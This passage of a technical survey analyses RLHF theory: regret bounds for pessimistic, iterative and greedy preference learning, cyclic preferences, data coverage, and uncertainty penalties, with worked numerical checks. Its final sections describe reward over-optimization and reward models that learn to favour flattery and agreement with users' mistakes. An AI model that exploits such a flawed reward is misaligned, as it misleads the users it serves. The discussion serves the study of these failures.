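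The pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most of order b times the uncertainty of the best policy's average embedding, so the data need to cover only the best policy. But this uncertainty can be large. If the differences Δ_i have length 1 and point equally often in all 4,096 directions, an embedding at distance 1 from v has an uncertainty of √4,096 = 64. The bound on the shortfall is then 616, or 4.1 without the factor S.

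Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve the dependence on d, n and coverage in the worst case. Their lower bound doesn't contain S, so it doesn't show that the factor of 150 is unavoidable.

The plain policy in this theorem has no KL penalty, and adding one can make a large difference. Suppose the reference model gives A and B about 50% each and C one in two million, and the estimated rewards are 0.85 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. The KL-regularized policy gives C a probability of 0.004% when the penalty weight β is 1, but 94% when β is 0.25. A strong penalty protects against the mistake much as pessimism does. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a rationale for the regularization in InstructGPT.

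### Collecting comparisons during training

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the theory to the KL-regularized objective and to newly collected comparisons. Their online algorithm uses two policies. The main policy maximizes the regularized objective under the current reward estimate. The second, the enhancer, favours responses whose embeddings differ from the main policy's in directions where the learner is uncertain, but it may differ from the main policy only as much as the expected information justifies. People compare a response from each policy, and the learner uses their choices to update its reward estimate.

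For linear rewards, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best regularized policy is of order

d² S²/ε²

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this is 43 billion if D = 1 and about 4 × 10^13 if D = 5. The proof also divides the comparisons into about 44,000 rounds. Xiong and colleagues note that developers often collect new comparisons weekly. At that pace, the rounds would take more than 800 years.

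Later work removes the enhancer. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, the learner draws one response from the best regularized policy for its current estimate and the other from the reference model. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* proves a stronger bound for this algorithm. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a list of N candidate reward functions that includes the true one, regret is of order

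(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ)

The proof first bounds the regret in a round by 1/β times the average squared error of the estimated reward, measured on responses from a policy between the current one and the best one. The probabilities that any two regularized policies give the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). Data from earlier rounds therefore also limit the error under the new policy, and this error falls in proportion to 1/t after t rounds. Summing over T rounds gives a regret bound that grows as log T, much more slowly than the √T in earlier bounds.

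An optimistic version of the algorithm replaces e^(2/β) · log T with the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted all earlier responses can still mispredict a new one. For linear rewards, the eluder dimension is about d, ignoring logarithms. The table compares the two bounds for a million rounds and d = 4,096. It omits the factor log(NT/δ), which multiplies both bounds.

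| β | Largest factor by which a response can become more likely | Greedy bound | Optimistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 102 | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1,509 | 8,192 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 7 × 10^10 | 40,960 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 6 × 10^19 | 81,920 |

The greedy bound is smaller only when β is above about 0.35, and at those values training can make a response at most 17 times as likely as it was before. For linear rewards in 4,096 dimensions, log(NT/δ) is roughly 60,000, so even the smallest entry gives a bound of about 6 million, although regret over a million rounds can't exceed 2 million. After 100 million rounds with β = 1, the bound on average regret is about 0.1.

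The reward scale makes this worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rewards between 0 and 1 imply that the best response beats the worst only 73% of the time. If rewards have a range of R, the exponent becomes 2R/β. A 99% win rate requires a reward difference of 4.6, which already gives a factor of about 10,000 when β = 1.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* compares greedy sampling with the optimistic algorithm in a simulation with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret when β was high or moderate, and the optimistic algorithm did better when β was very low. These results match the predicted pattern, but the problem is so small that good actions are easy to find.

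### Features that change during training

Zhu and colleagues assume a fixed embedding, as do Xiong and colleagues, but reward-model training usually changes it. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to construct a valid confidence bound for features that change slowly.

A weaker form of the greedy theorem still holds after this change. The theorem doesn't require linear rewards, so the N candidates can be all the reward functions that a network can represent. A network with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^(128 billion) settings, so log N is about 9 × 10^10. With β = 1, the regret bound becomes informative only after about 10^13 comparisons.

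The theorem assumes that one of the network's parameter settings gives the true reward, and that training finds the setting that best fits the data. Training a large network by gradient descent doesn't guarantee either condition. Real networks also learn from far fewer comparisons than the theorem requires, so their success must depend on something that the number of parameter settings doesn't capture.

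### Comparisons that fit no single reward

The Bradley-Terry model implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C is at least as high as either of those two rates. Annotators can violate this as a group even when each has consistent tastes. If equal numbers of people rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, which is the cycle from the earlier example.

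*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulates populations in which random shares of people hold each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of these populations produce such cycles. Real tastes aren't random in this way, so the figure shows that cycles don't require an unusual mixture of rankings, but it doesn't measure how often they occur among annotators.

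Pairwise comparisons can hide disagreement even when there is no cycle. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A-B-C and the other half C-B-A. Every pair then splits evenly, just as if everyone were indifferent. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report more generally that pairwise data can't identify the different types of annotator, and that learners need rankings of three or more responses. In this example, full rankings would show that nobody puts B first. Splitting rankings into anonymous pairs, as a standard reward-model loss does, discards that information.

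Many pipelines now use language models as judges, and these judges' preferences violate the assumption too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity for every combination of model and dataset it tests. Random noise around a single ranking can't explain these violations. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that such inconsistency is common and worse in weaker judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo generally became less consistent as the systems it compared became closer in quality. This could be a problem for online training, where both responses often come from similar policies.

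When no reward fits the preferences, the estimated reward depends on which pairs the developer collects. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first and B last. If the data contain only comparisons with C, the fit ranks B first and A last. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise, but it can't show which ranking is right.

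The Bradley-Terry model can still be a useful summary of preferences that contain cycles. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses language models to judge pairs of text summaries and checks the resulting rankings against human ratings. The judges' answers contained cycles, but for most judges and criteria, a Bradley-Terry fit agreed better with people than averaging each summary's win probabilities did. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles mainly as errors and reports that filtering them out works in practice, but it acknowledges that some are genuine, for instance when one response is more accurate and another more creative.

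### Learning preferences without a reward

Some theorems drop the Bradley-Terry model and learn the win probability for each pair directly. The target is then a policy that does at least as well as any other when the two compete, after both pay a KL penalty. It satisfies

π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(W(y, π)/β)

where W(y, π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. The policy appears on both sides, because how good a response is depends on its competitors. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses the fact that exactly one policy satisfies this condition.

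In the last example, when the KL penalty is very weak, the solution gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3. This mixture wins half the time against each of the three responses. A reward-based learner trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would almost always produce A, which loses to C 60% of the time.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* proves that greedy sampling also works here, with a regret bound in which e^(3/β) replaces e^(2/β). This makes the bound about 22,000 times larger when β = 0.1. The theorem also requires the true win probabilities to be in the class that the learner searches, so it allows cycles but not arbitrary preferences. It doesn't resolve disagreement among annotators either, because a response that 60% of people prefer still beats one that the other 40% need.

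### Data that cover the target policy

Offline datasets come from earlier models, so they may contain few responses like those the best policy would give. Raheja and Pochhi summarize a theorem by Song and colleagues under which offline methods such as DPO need data that cover every policy, while online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best one. In a theorem by Zhu and colleagues, pessimism gives a similar advantage without new data. Their guarantee also holds with any well-covered policy as the comparison, so if the data cover the best policy poorly, the learner is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as the policies they do cover, though these may be much worse than the best.

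"Online" can mean that training generates new responses, or that people also judge them. PPO generates new responses throughout training but usually scores them with a frozen reward model. Xiong and colleagues count this as offline learning because no person judges the new responses. The policy can start producing responses that the reward model scores wrongly, and generating more of them won't reveal the error. Their online theorem applies only if new human judgments correct the reward model.

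Some developers do collect such judgments. Xiong and colleagues report that Meta started Llama 2's preference training with 1.5 million public comparisons and collected another 1.4 million during training. Meta varied the model version and the sampling temperature to make the two responses in each comparison differ. Both methods serve the same purpose as the enhancer, but neither measures how uncertain the reward estimate is.

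Xiong and colleagues also tested an iterative version of DPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 77,000 comparisons of helpful responses. They used a larger reward model in place of human raters, so the experiment doesn't test how people would judge the responses. Their methods beat both DPO and a variant that trains on new responses scored by a learned reward model. But that variant had beaten DPO in earlier work without any new human judgments, so new responses can help even without new feedback.

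### Computing the policy

Zhu and colleagues assume that the learner can find the policy with the highest pessimistic score, and Xiong and colleagues assume that it can compute the best regularized policy exactly. Real pipelines approximate these policies with gradient descent or by choosing among sampled responses.

The offline guarantee allows for some error. If the policy's pessimistic score is within ε of the maximum, the bound on its true shortfall grows by at most ε. But ε is hard to determine because nobody can compute the maximum over all responses.

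Sampling from the regularized policy is harder. Xiong and colleagues consider rejection sampling, in which the learner keeps some of the reference model's responses and discards the rest. If the reward of typical responses is 1 below that of the best and β is 0.1, the learner keeps only e^(−10) of them, or about one in 22,000. They therefore lower β gradually over 11 steps, so that each step keeps about 40%. Each step needs a model that samples accurately from the previous step's policy, so training errors can accumulate.

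The greedy theorem depends more heavily on exact computation. Its proof requires every policy used in training to stay within a fixed ratio of the reference model, which gradient training doesn't ensure. Xiong and colleagues cite a PPO run by Anthropic in which the KL divergence exceeded 25. The theorem doesn't apply to that run unless the policy was computed exactly. An exact policy can diverge that far only if the reward range R is at least 25 times β, which makes the factor e^(2R/β) in the bound at least e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

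### Does pessimism help on real responses?

The offline theory predicts that choosing the highest-scoring response will eventually make results worse as the number of responses grows, and that penalizing uncertain scores will help. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH-500) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). They sampled up to 512 responses per problem and used a reward model to choose one.

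To estimate uncertainty, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the language model's own responses to GSM8K training problems. The network predicts well on typical responses and badly on unusual ones, so they subtracted a multiple of its squared error from the reward. They also tried ignoring the reward and choosing the response with the smallest error. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the number of samples that worked best and for 512 samples.

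| Response chosen by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BBH-Hard, best | BBH-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Smallest error only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Both predictions hold on all three datasets. With 512 samples, the penalty raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K. But the bottom row shows that ignoring the reward works almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing typical responses, which differs from the theorem's explanation. The reward model may have scored these problems poorly. The prediction error also isn't a confidence bound, so the penalized score isn't guaranteed to be below the true reward. And the experiment tests pessimism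 only in choosing among finished responses, not in training the model.

The approach can also work in training. Xiong and colleagues describe earlier work that trained five reward models and subtracted the variance of their scores, which substantially reduced over-optimization in both PPO and best-of-N sampling. They also derive a pessimistic version of DPO. If u(y) is the penalty for response y, the loss becomes

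−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] + u(y_w) − u(y_l) )

If the winner is more uncertain than the loser, the added margin already accounts for part of the win, so training raises the winner's probability less. The formula is exact if u is known, but Xiong and colleagues call estimating uncertainty in neural networks an open problem.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

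The theory also offers guidance on which pairs of responses to label when labels are limited. Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing responses whose embeddings differ in a direction that the data cover poorly. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs that are nearly tied, and proves a bound on the number of labels, which adapts to the problem's difficulty. Near-ties are informative because the logistic function is steepest at a reward difference of 0. Its slope is 1/4 there and about 1/150 at a difference of 5, so a near-tie gives about 38 times as much information about a small change in reward as a pair that differs by 5.

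This reasoning assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. In practice, annotators may also disagree on near-ties, or a judge may be inconsistent on them. The model treats these effects as ordinary noise, but more labels won't average them out.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests active selection in online DPO with modern language models. Its method selects prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then filters the response pairs by the difference in their rewards. As the title indicates, active selection had trouble beating random selection with the same labeling budget. One possible reason is that a strong pretrained model already produces varied and relevant responses, so a random pair is informative enough. This is consistent with the theorems, because a worst-case bound doesn't determine how much active selection will help in an ordinary case.

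### How much does practice owe to the theorems?

The case for the theorems is that they identify causes of failure and suggest remedies, even when their constants are useless. The offline theorem explains why a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead an optimizer, a problem that testing on held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal. It also led to the penalties that Yu and colleagues, among others, have tested. The online results explain why it is valuable to collect new judgments of the current policy's responses, and why the KL penalty affects exploration as well as the final policy.

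Practice often came before theory. The InstructGPT team used a KL penalty before Zhu and colleagues explained it, and Xiong and colleagues cite existing pipelines at Anthropic and Meta as approximate versions of their algorithm. Developers chose these methods because they worked in experiments. The theoretical recommendations also conflict. Xiong and colleagues recommend deliberate exploration, while the results for greedy methods show that it can be unnecessary. Both recommendations rest on upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a method performs better.

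The theorems' qualitative predictions about over-optimization have held up on language models, but their more specific guidance on which comparisons to collect has been less successful. A developer can't use the theorems to work out how many comparisons to buy or how low to set β.

### Low regret and safe behaviour

A proof that a policy has almost no regret against a learned reward covers only that reward. If the learned reward is within ε of the true reward for every response, the policy's shortfall in true reward is at most its average regret plus 2ε. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one harmful response has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1, then ε is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, because it exceeds the largest possible shortfall.

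*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) explains that reward models can learn to favour length, an agreeable tone or flattery, because these often accompany the preferred responses in training data. If most preferred responses agree with the user, the model may reward agreement even when the user is wrong. A policy with low regret under that reward would then reliably agree with users' mistakes.

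Using the true reward would solve only part of the problem, because regret is an average. If a policy gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 conversations, and each case loses 1 unit of reward, its average regret rises by only 0.0001. Latham and Moharrami make the same point about their own guarantee, which concerns an average over a given distribution of prompts. It doesn't cover individual prompts or responses, or a change in what users ask, such as when an attacker searches for prompts that cause failures.

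Comparisons also can't show whether a response meets a fixed threshold of acceptability because, as Latham and Moharrami note, preferences depend only on differences in reward. If two responses to a dangerous request both explain how to make a weapon, an annotator comparing them can say which is better but not that both are unacceptable. A developer who wants to enforce a minimum standard has to ask annotators about it directly or include in the comparison a response known to meet it, such as a refusal.
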